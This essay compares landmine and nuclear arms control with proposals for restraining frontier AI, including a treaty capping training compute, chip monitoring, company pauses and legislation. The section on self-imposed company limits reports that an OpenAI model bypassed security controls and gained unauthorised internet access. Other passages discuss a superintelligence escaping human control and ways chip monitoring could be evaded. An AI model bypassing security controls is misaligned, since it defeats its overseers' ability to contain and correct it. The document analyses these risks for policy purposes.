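Other countries could learn whether Russia used landmines without spying on it. By the mid-1990s, UN talks had produced only modest limits on mines because every state had to agree to them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a stricter treaty without the others. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, and it took effect in March 1999. Members may never use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten. The treaty does not ban mines designed for use against vehicles.

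*Landmine Monitor*, an annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, is the main source on the treaty's effects. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) cites the survey's figure of more than 55 million mines destroyed by 94 countries. The treaty also influenced some countries outside it. The United States stayed out because it wanted mines to defend South Korea. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, it stopped producing mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The Trump administration reversed this policy in December 2025.

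Five countries that border Russia left the treaty within two months of one another, the first members ever to leave. The notification dates in the table come from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). The plans come mostly from The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) and Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu*, which both report on *Landmine Monitor 2026*.

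| Country | Joined | Notified the UN | Withdrawal took effect | Plans for mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | None announced when ministers proposed leaving |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Reportedly wants to buy mines with EU funds |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Talks with Poland and Ukraine on production |
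| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | To start producing one million in 2028 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | To buy almost 15 million from Polish makers |

Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, according to Opanasenko's *Finland to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*. Poland's lower house voted 413 to 15 to leave, according to Bereziuk's *Poland to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*.

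The governments gave much the same reasons. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), the four ministers said that threats from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their armies needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Poland told the treaty's other members that "effective disarmament cannot be one-sided". RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia notifies UN of withdrawal from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said his country must not accept limits that its adversary ignores. In *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb*, Stubb cited the long border with Russia, although he said that Finland faced no immediate military threat.

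In terms of the two-state example, these countries believed p was zero. Restraint then yields 0 and using the weapon yields 1, in either version. Better inspections would not have helped, because Russia had never joined and so had no promise to break.

But Russia was also outside the treaty when all five countries joined it. They later came to think a Russian invasion was more likely, and therefore that being without mines might do them more harm. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012 and now plans to make a million new ones. The treaty also lacked trade limits like the Montreal Protocol's, so countries that left faced criticism but no material penalty.

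The treaty's rules encouraged these countries to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the country is then at war, it stays bound until the war ends. The drafters wanted to stop armies from dropping the treaty just when they were most tempted to use mines. But the rule also gives a government that expects to be invaded a reason to leave in peacetime. Ukraine was already at war and could not withdraw, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) explains the suspension as an attempt to fight on the same terms as Russia, but considers it legally doubtful. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*, the other members decided that the treaty doesn't allow suspension and that Ukraine is still bound. Ukraine is nevertheless making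 and using anti-personnel mines, including some that it drops from drones.

### Do the mines work?

The withdrawals make sense only if anti-personnel mines do something that legal weapons can't. According to the Barents Observer, the Finnish military believes the mines would slow an attacker, reduce Finnish casualties and suit a conscript army because they are simple to use. Estonia was more cautious, describing its decision in an official notice, published in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), as "based on the assumption" that mines could do much to restrict an invader's movements when combined with other weapons.

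Critics dispute that assumption. Humanity & Inclusion's *Ukraine announces departure from Ottawa Treaty* (2025) claims that many reports show anti-personnel mines no longer work in modern war. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International told a press conference that nobody in the Polish debate had presented data showing that the mines had stopped Russian troops in Ukraine. Military experts cited by Portal Obronny said that a series of defensive barriers hindered Russian troops, not anti-personnel mines.

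The data Ploszka asks for would be very hard to produce, because armies lay anti-personnel mines among anti-vehicle mines, trenches and artillery, partly to stop soldiers from clearing the anti-vehicle mines by hand. Using them this way also means that their advantage over the permitted alternatives could be small. But a general who is unsure whether a weapon works has little reason to go without it if the enemy has it. If keeping the weapon is a mistake, farmers and children are the most likely to be harmed, after the war. Civilians made up 84% of the 6,929 people whom *Landmine Monitor* counted as killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025.

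Norway also borders Russia but planned to stay in the mine ban treaty, according to UNN's *Finland starts the process of withdrawing from the anti-personnel mine ban treaty*. Its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the Arctic, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long. Norway had also hosted the treaty's final negotiations, so leaving would have been more embarrassing for it.

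Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Treaty on 1 May 2026, during a war, after years of citing its security situation as a reason not to. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) presents this as an example to other countries. But Lebanon says it has never produced or exported anti-personnel mines, and mines and other explosives left from earlier wars killed at least 167 people there between 2015 and 2024. It gave up a weapon that had mostly hurt its own people. Lebanon's decision shows that war doesn't always push states away from the treaty, but it doesn't show that a country in Finland's position would stay.

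### Nuclear weapons: most programmes ended

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and governments abandoned most of the weapons programmes that Maas counted.

The first attempt at nuclear control failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first. Each feared being the only one restrained for a time. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. They think a treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Their work is one of 43 on what nuclear history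 implies for AI that Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Some of these works suggest controlling advanced computer chips the way inspectors control bomb material.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear states and binds every other member not to build nuclear weapons. In return, those members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate on disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

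Governments gave up their nuclear weapons programmes for different reasons. Sweden stopped in the 1960s, when its military found that a few small bombs would take money from conventional forces. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under pressure from the United States, which also protected them. South Africa had built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, after Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola and as apartheid was ending. Ukraine handed its Soviet warheads to Russia by 1996 in exchange for money, fuel and a Russian promise to respect its borders. Ukraine never had full control of those warheads, so it isn't clear that it gave up a working deterrent. But Russia broke the promise in 2014, and other governments can see that it did not protect Ukraine.

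States that don't want nuclear weapons are the most likely to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so membership alone is weak evidence that the treaty restrains its members. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to adjust for this and still found that joining made a country less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller (2014) attributes part of the restraint to American laws of the late 1970s that threatened to cut off aid. He argues that countries dependent on the United States rarely started weapons programmes after that, so the sanctions worked mostly by deterring them. Both findings depend on how researchers date secret programmes, but they are consistent with what happened in South Korea and Taiwan.

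### What nuclear inspectors can and can't do

Nuclear weapons are easier to inspect than biological ones because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large, unusual plants. Each country declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the stores between visits. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. If the material is ready for use in a weapon, they aim to detect the loss within about a month.

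The system had a serious gap, because inspectors normally visited only the sites a government had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had been trying to enrich uranium at secret sites. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, though countries can decline to sign it.

In 1992, inspectors in North Korea analysed samples of plutonium and found that the country must have made more than it had declared. Other governments then alternated between sanctions and offers of aid, but they weren't willing to risk a war that could destroy Seoul, and China kept trading with the North. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The chance of detection had been high, but the penalty was too small to deter a government that valued the bomb so much.

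A severe penalty can damage inspections. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Within weeks Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer confirm the location of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. The attacks probably delayed any Iranian bomb, but they made a secret one harder to detect.

### The argument over a nuclear taboo

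No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Fear of retaliation explains why the superpowers never used them on each other, but not why the United States held back in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a moral prohibition had developed against using them. Her evidence comes mainly from archives and interviews. In 1953, for example, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who wanted to use nuclear weapons, complained that a "false distinction" set them apart from others. His complaint suggests that the distinction was already an obstacle. By 1991, she argues, American leaders hardly considered a nuclear attack on Iraq.

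The archives also contain practical reasons for restraint, since leaders have little temptation to use nuclear weapons when they see no good target. In 1966 a group of scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that nuclear weapons would achieve little in Vietnam, where the targets were small and scattered. Colin Powell, the top American general in 1991, wrote in his memoirs that he had ordered a study of nuclear strikes on Iraqi forces and found that destroying a single dispersed division would take a considerable number of weapons.

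Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tried to separate the two explanations with an experiment, published as *Atomic Aversion* in 2013. They asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a Syrian laboratory, and to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike. The nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success in every group, while the conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance. About 19% preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, rising to about 51% when the conventional strike had a 45% chance. People who opposed nuclear use mostly feared a precedent that might lead others to use the weapons on America or its allies. Their reasoning resembles the two-state example more than a taboo.

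In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino tested whether Americans would accept mass civilian deaths. Nearly 800 people read a scenario in which an American invasion of Iran had stalled. The president could continue and lose 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to force a surrender by bombing the city of Mashhad.

| Alternative to continuing the invasion | Share who preferred it |
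|---|---|
| Nuclear strike that kills 100,000 Iranian civilians | 56% |
| Nuclear strike that kills 2 million Iranian civilians | 48% |
| Conventional bombing that kills 100,000 Iranian civilians | 67% |

The 11-point gap between the nuclear and conventional attacks with equal deaths roughly measures aversion to the nuclear weapon itself. That aversion is small, and most respondents were willing to break an older rule against deliberately killing civilians.

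Later surveys have mostly repeated the result. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) found that many people in Britain, France, Israel and the United States would choose nuclear weapons if they were clearly more effective. In a 2019 survey by Alida Haworth, Sagan and Valentino, about a third of Americans would have supported a preventive nuclear strike on North Korea. But Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells (2021) found less support when they described what a nuclear explosion does to its victims, and Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) found less support for bombing a city when they first asked people about the ethics and the law.

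Tannenwald can reply that her theory is about leaders, who have advisers, allies and time to think, while survey respondents answer within minutes and bear no responsibility for the decision. That is fair, but a president losing a war would also hear from the voters who answered these surveys. The experiments are strong evidence against a taboo in the strict sense among the public, because people who considered nuclear use unthinkable would not change their answer when the conventional missile became less reliable. They are much weaker evidence about why leaders held back, since few leaders have faced a choice in which nuclear weapons offered such a clear military advantage. Russia's threats during the war in Ukraine have not settled the question either. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon there, but the reason could be a lack of good targets, warnings from China and India, or fear of NATO's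 response.

### Threat, verification and usefulness

Military usefulness is the best guide to which weapons states will give up. Nixon renounced biological weapons because the United States had more effective weapons, and Lebanon gave up mines that mostly hurt its own citizens. Usefulness explains little about timing, however. Anti-personnel mines were about as useful to Finland in 2012, when it joined the treaty banning them, as in 2025, when it decided to leave. A growing external threat explains that change much better. A shared threat can also support a restriction, as when the superpowers' fear of each other and of new nuclear states made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible.

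Verification matters only where a rival has made a promise. It might have reassured the Soviet Union or exposed its violations, but it was irrelevant to Russia's landmines, which Russia had never promised to give up. Even after good inspections, someone must be willing to act on the findings. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has permanent inspectors, who oversaw the destruction of every stockpile that members declared. Syria joined in 2013, gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017. Inspectors established what had happened, but Russia protected Syria in the Security Council.

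South Korea has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though North Korea broke its promise not to build nuclear weapons and now has them. Polls regularly find that around 70% of South Koreans want a bomb of their own, and the treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice. But by leaving, South Korea would risk sanctions that could ruin its export economy, and it already has a substitute for the bomb in the American promise to defend it. Finland, Poland and the other countries that left the landmine treaty faced no such penalty, and NATO membership did not persuade them that they could do without mines. If South Koreans lost confidence in the American promise, they would have much the same reasons to leave.

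## What the record implies for restraining advanced AI

People who want to slow the development of AI have searched these histories for evidence that it can be done. They mostly worry about frontier models, the largest general-purpose systems, which companies train by running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They fear that a later generation could become a superintelligence, able to outdo people at every mental task, and escape human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything.

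### What researchers take from the cases

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas lists three things that helped states to abandon a technology on their own: a long and uncertain development without products to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He thinks AI has these only weakly or not at all, and that it also lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible. He concludes that history suggests some ways to restrain AI, such as changing how policymakers see it or redirecting investment in the hardware, but offers no blueprint. He wants restraint to be available as a backup in case nobody finds a way to make advanced AI safe.

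AI Impacts expects social norms to be the kind of restraint that carries over best to AI. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would be fined and lose its standing in medicine, and the world would be safer if training a dangerous AI against the rules seemed equally villainous. But the taboo on geoengineering worked in a field that barely existed, whereas many people have already built careers in AI. Restrictions on AI may also need to be more complete than those on other technologies. Two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, so a restriction that stops most plants removes most of the danger. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a restriction that worked as well as the ones on nuclear power would still be inadequate.

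Harrison studied the protests against GM crops to see whether AI protesters could copy them. Small demonstrations had been enough in Europe because the public was already uneasy, trigger events occurred, and Green parties sat in several governments. In 2023 he thought that the public was also uneasy about AI but that no party in power wanted a pause, and he considered a pause unlikely in the short run. He also doubted that boycotts would work. Supermarkets dropped GM ingredients to keep their customers, but AI companies were then deliberately losing money and gave many of their products away.

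In the works on nuclear history that Hatz reviewed, the most useful lessons are often warnings. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and concludes that an AI developer can't count on a secret lead to give it time for safety work at the end. Other authors found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously discussed plans that would normally have seemed naive, such as the Baruch Plan. Those plans failed, but they show that a frightening technology can briefly make politicians consider a wider range of policies. Hatz argues that such lessons can be useful even if AI doesn't closely resemble the bomb, and that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. That is right, but it also means the analogy can suggest policies without giving much reason to expect them to work.

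### How AI differs

Critics of these comparisons say that AI, unlike nuclear reactors or land mines, is a general-purpose technology. The same AI model can write software, translate a contract or help plan a cyberattack, so they argue that a government can't restrict the harm without affecting much of the economy.

People also use AI already. When Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software that disguises a user's location rose by 400%. European shoppers made no comparable effort to get GM tomatoes. Investors have even more at stake. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised 81.3 billion dollars when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It is much clearer who would make money from AI than it was in the cases that AI Impacts examined.

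It is also hard to define what a restriction would cover. A half-built reactor is easy to recognise, but AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Finally, rival states want the technology for their own security.

The usual reply is that a rule could cover only the training of systems more capable than today's, leaving people with the ones they already use. An ordinary user would then be tempted only by the gain from next year's model over this year's, which may be small. The temptation is much larger for a company, because it could use a better model to win its rivals' customers, and it might be larger still for an army.

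Defenders of restriction also point out that training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, whose production depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can supply. In one of the papers in Hatz's review, Mauricio Baker concludes that checking compliance with an AI treaty could be about as manageable as checking compliance with nuclear ones if inspectors concentrated on hardware and developed their methods in advance. In another, Girish Sastry and colleagues agree that chips can be controlled in ways that software can't, but warn against comparing them too closely with uranium. Chips don't emit radiation that inspectors could detect. A thief could also copy the file containing a finished model, after which controls on training would no longer matter.

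### One proposal for a halt

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. They propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would measure the size of a training run by the number of calculations the chips perform.

| Calculations in the training run | Rule |
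|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The treaty's upper limit on training is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would explicitly exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

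To check compliance, governments would first find existing chips through sales records, electricity consumption, spies and informers. They would then track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have continuous access to the monitored chips until engineers developed tamper-proof devices that could do part of the monitoring.

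The limit of 16 chips makes sense given how long a cheat would need. Under favourable assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful calculations a second, so they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a run 27 times smaller would produce the same result, and the 16 chips could finish it in about four weeks.

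The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general AI systems more capable. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research ban is still the weakest part of the plan, because research can be done without a dedicated building and the Soviet Union hid tens of thousands of bioweapons workers for years.

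Countries that broke the rules or stayed outside would face export controls and sanctions, and then unspecified action to disrupt their projects. This might work against a small state. But if the United States or China broke the rules, the other would have to punish it as the only other founding member, and neither could easily sanction the other without hurting itself. North Korea was able to get a nuclear bomb even though its protectors were much weaker than either country.

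The halt has no end date, and Scher and colleagues expect it might last for decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in controlling AI, agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and can develop one in an internationally monitored project. These conditions are reasonable but as open to dispute as the Overshoot Commission's conditions for geoengineering, so the halt could easily become a permanent ban.

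The plan might also look less even-handed to Beijing than its drafters intend. They list the loss of America's lead among its drawbacks, but American companies would keep their existing models while the training limit would stop Chinese companies from catching up. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan over a similar complaint.

Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, raised a different objection in November 2026, when he told a conference panel that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". He was answering Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who had called for a pause (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Scher and colleagues reply that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research, and that a private company with a superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. Bans on other technologies have not needed a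 police state. But the objection would be much stronger if training methods improved so much that people could train dangerous AI on a home computer. Scher and colleagues admit that monitoring home computers may be impossible, and they think it would be wrong to try.

They also admitted in 2025 that no government was ready to sign. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), another MIRI paper, suggests first building an "off switch", the laws, institutions and monitoring that would let governments stop AI development if they later decided to. A government that doubts the danger could still agree to that. But building the switch would not settle who decides to use it, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

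### Limits that companies set for themselves

Biologists showed in 1974 that scientists could stop an experiment without a law, at least for seven months. AI companies made several similar attempts in 2026, with much more money at stake.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't make its models adequately safe, regardless of what other companies did. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company gave up the original promise when competition made it harder to keep.

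In September OpenAI paused training and testing of most of its strongest models after one of them bypassed security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The same month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had also dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By 19 November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, *AI #195*. OpenAI may have fixed the problem by then, but either way customers waited only a couple of months for a newer model.

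Anthropic then announced on 30 November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its behaviour. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later ones more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how people build and govern it.

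Tech Trenches' critical blog *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since nobody else saw the original schedule and the company will decide for itself when it is ready. It accepts that the schedule changed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October, and a false statement there could bring lawsuits. UA.News reports that smaller experiments continued during the delay, but that dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, with over a hundred more to follow. Moving that many people is expensive, so it is better evidence of intent than the delay.

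These pauses are far too recent to show whether they will last. None has yet lasted as long as the biologists' moratorium, and the company that imposed each one can lift it without asking anyone. Even the much older 14-day rule on embryos proved little about durability until scientists were able to break it.

Employees might be a stronger check than their employers' promises. In July 2026, people working at AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on slowing down, two months before Amodei gave his first essay on the subject the same title. A letter doesn't oblige a company to do anything, but researchers who are hard to replace could refuse to train a model, as British seafarers refused to handle radioactive waste. So far, researchers who object have mostly written about their concerns or resigned.

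### Laws and defaults

In Europe, a company needs approval before anyone can plant a GM crop. Companies in the United States and the EU can train a frontier model without approval, so training goes ahead unless a government intervenes.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 shows how a restriction can weaken before it takes effect. The Act places duties on companies whose AI helps make sensitive decisions, such as whom to hire, and many of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The same amendment introduced a ban, starting in December 2026, on AI-generated intimate images of real people and child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers found it easier to ban material with obvious victims and no legitimate industry defending it than to regulate software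 that thousands of firms wanted to use.

Illinois required audits of frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An audit gives outsiders some of the information they lack about Anthropic's delay, but it doesn't stop a company from training anything. A state that banned training would probably lose the data centres to another state.

Amodei wants Congress to go further. His proposals include mandatory testing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and a regulator that could block a dangerous model. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, and let the government temporarily halt development of a model too powerful to contain. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published an essay favouring limits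 on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They also want common standards, so that a careful company doesn't lose out to a hasty one.

DuPont supported a treaty on CFCs for a similar reason, but it also had substitutes to sell. AI companies have nothing comparable, but they could still profit from a halt, because their current models would stay on sale while their biggest expense fell, and rules that are expensive to follow might keep smaller rivals out. These interests make the companies' support more believable, but also suggest it would fade if a law favoured somebody else.

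The law may change soonest on chips. In late 2026, American negotiators were trying to add three bills on chip exports, which Amodei supports, to a defence law that Congress must pass by the end of the year. The American ban on heritable embryo editing has lasted for over a decade as part of a similar must-pass law. The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, tightening and loosening the limits several times. These limits are the oldest important restriction in this field, but they restrain a rival, so they provide little evidence about whether Americans would restrain themselves.

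### Polls, protest and lobbying

Most Americans tell pollsters they want caution on AI. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. That October the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, published a survey in which 64% said that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. The second result is harder to interpret because it combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want a safety test, and "until it is safe" is an easy condition to accept. A question that mentioned losing the lead to China might get a different answer.

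Until recently, Americans' opinions about AI had little political weight. In one survey from around 2023, fewer than 0.5% of Americans called AI the most important political issue. Harrison objected that hardly anyone named Medicare either, and politicians still avoid cutting it, but Medicare has tens of millions of beneficiaries who would notice a cut the same month. American opposition to GM food is a better comparison because it was widespread in surveys but had little effect.

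The Business Times says that sweeping Democratic victories in the November 2026 midterm elections, together with public worry about security and jobs, made AI safety laws more likely. Krueger (2026), an AI researcher who founded a campaign group, goes further in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* and reads the results as support for a pause on AI itself. An election with dozens of issues can't show that voters want a pause, and they may dislike a data centre next door because of its noise or their electricity bills. Such local objections could still slow construction, as they have slowed Italy's search for a nuclear waste storage site.

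People who use AI may not defend it. YouGov found in 2023 that frequent users were more worried about it than others. Protesters have also gained a new target since Harrison wrote, now that Anthropic is publicly traded. Mowshowitz lists a protest there on the day its shares began trading. A public company has to care about its reputation with investors as well as staff, but much of Anthropic's revenue comes from other businesses, which are less likely than shoppers to leave because of a demonstration.

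Harrison's comparison of lobbying has held up less well. In 2023 he thought that AI companies probably spent no more on influencing policy than the biotechnology industry had. That industry spent over $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. This soon changed, as Harrison had warned it could. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. The industry is divided, as the chemical industry was over CFCs, but the side that wants fewer rules started with more money.

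### How long a lead lasts

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither step limits what either country can build. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, several years before they agreed on any limit to their nuclear arsenals, so the AI agreement could be a first step toward limits, though it may also go no further.

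Without an agreement, the United States can slow down only as long as it stays ahead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first and that companies can build it safely.

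In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says he thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, more time than any American lead could provide. He therefore thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he thinks American companies should resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

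The two disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. A law that binds only American companies might be enough if the work takes six months, but if it takes ten years, China would gain the lead under such a law long before the work was finished. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and a government that waits to find out will have fewer options if the work does take ten years.

The prospects for a treaty also depend heavily on what leaders believe a superintelligence would do. If both governments thought it would probably escape control and kill everyone, they would be in an assurance game, and enough trust could sustain a treaty. If both thought they could control it and win a lasting military advantage, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and trust would not be enough. Evidence about the danger could therefore help a treaty as much as better inspections would. After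 1945, governments knew what a nuclear weapon had done to Hiroshima. They have no comparable demonstration for AI, and many people who want a halt fear that the first one would come too late.

Detection also looks harder than the proposals for tracking chips assume. Mowshowitz describes allegations that smugglers moved billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into China. If the allegations are even roughly true, a treaty's inspectors would start with many chips whose location only one side knows.

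### Which lessons carry over

The table compares conditions that helped earlier restrictions with the position of frontier AI in late 2026.

| What helped | Where | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Most people gave up nothing they valued | GM food in Europe | False for today's models; may be true of models nobody has trained yet |
| The restriction continued if nobody could agree | GM approvals, German reactors | Not in the United States or the EU |
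| Producers had something else to sell | CFCs | Only their existing models |
| No industry existed yet | Recombinant DNA | Absent |
| The work needed rare, bulky equipment | Nuclear weapons | True of training, but not of copying a finished model |
| A simple limit that anyone could check | Embryo research | Possible, but the limit would have to fall as methods improve |

Lessons about defaults, trigger events and organised interests depend least on the technology, because they concern how governments and companies behave. However AI develops, a law requiring approval before training would help its supporters as the EU's rules helped opponents of GM crops. The lessons from GM food about consumers and from geoengineering about scientific taboos transfer much less well, because people didn't miss GM products and geoengineering had hardly started as a field.

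Halts made reactors harder to revive, but it is unclear whether a halt would do the same to AI. Engineers learned to build reactors by building them, whereas AI Impacts suspects that dangerous AI could advance with very little public use. A long halt would still send money and talented people elsewhere, which should slow the discovery of cheaper training methods. But a government that kept one copy of a frontier model would keep all the skill stored in it and could restart from there.

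AI Impacts also suggests studying the ethics boards that review medical trials as a model for AI. Fear of blame makes these boards cautious, and it might lead an AI regulator to hold back a risky model even under heavy commercial pressure. But politicians would press an American regulator to hurry as soon as a Chinese company released a better model, much as European politicians pressed the European Medicines Agency to approve COVID-19 vaccines faster.
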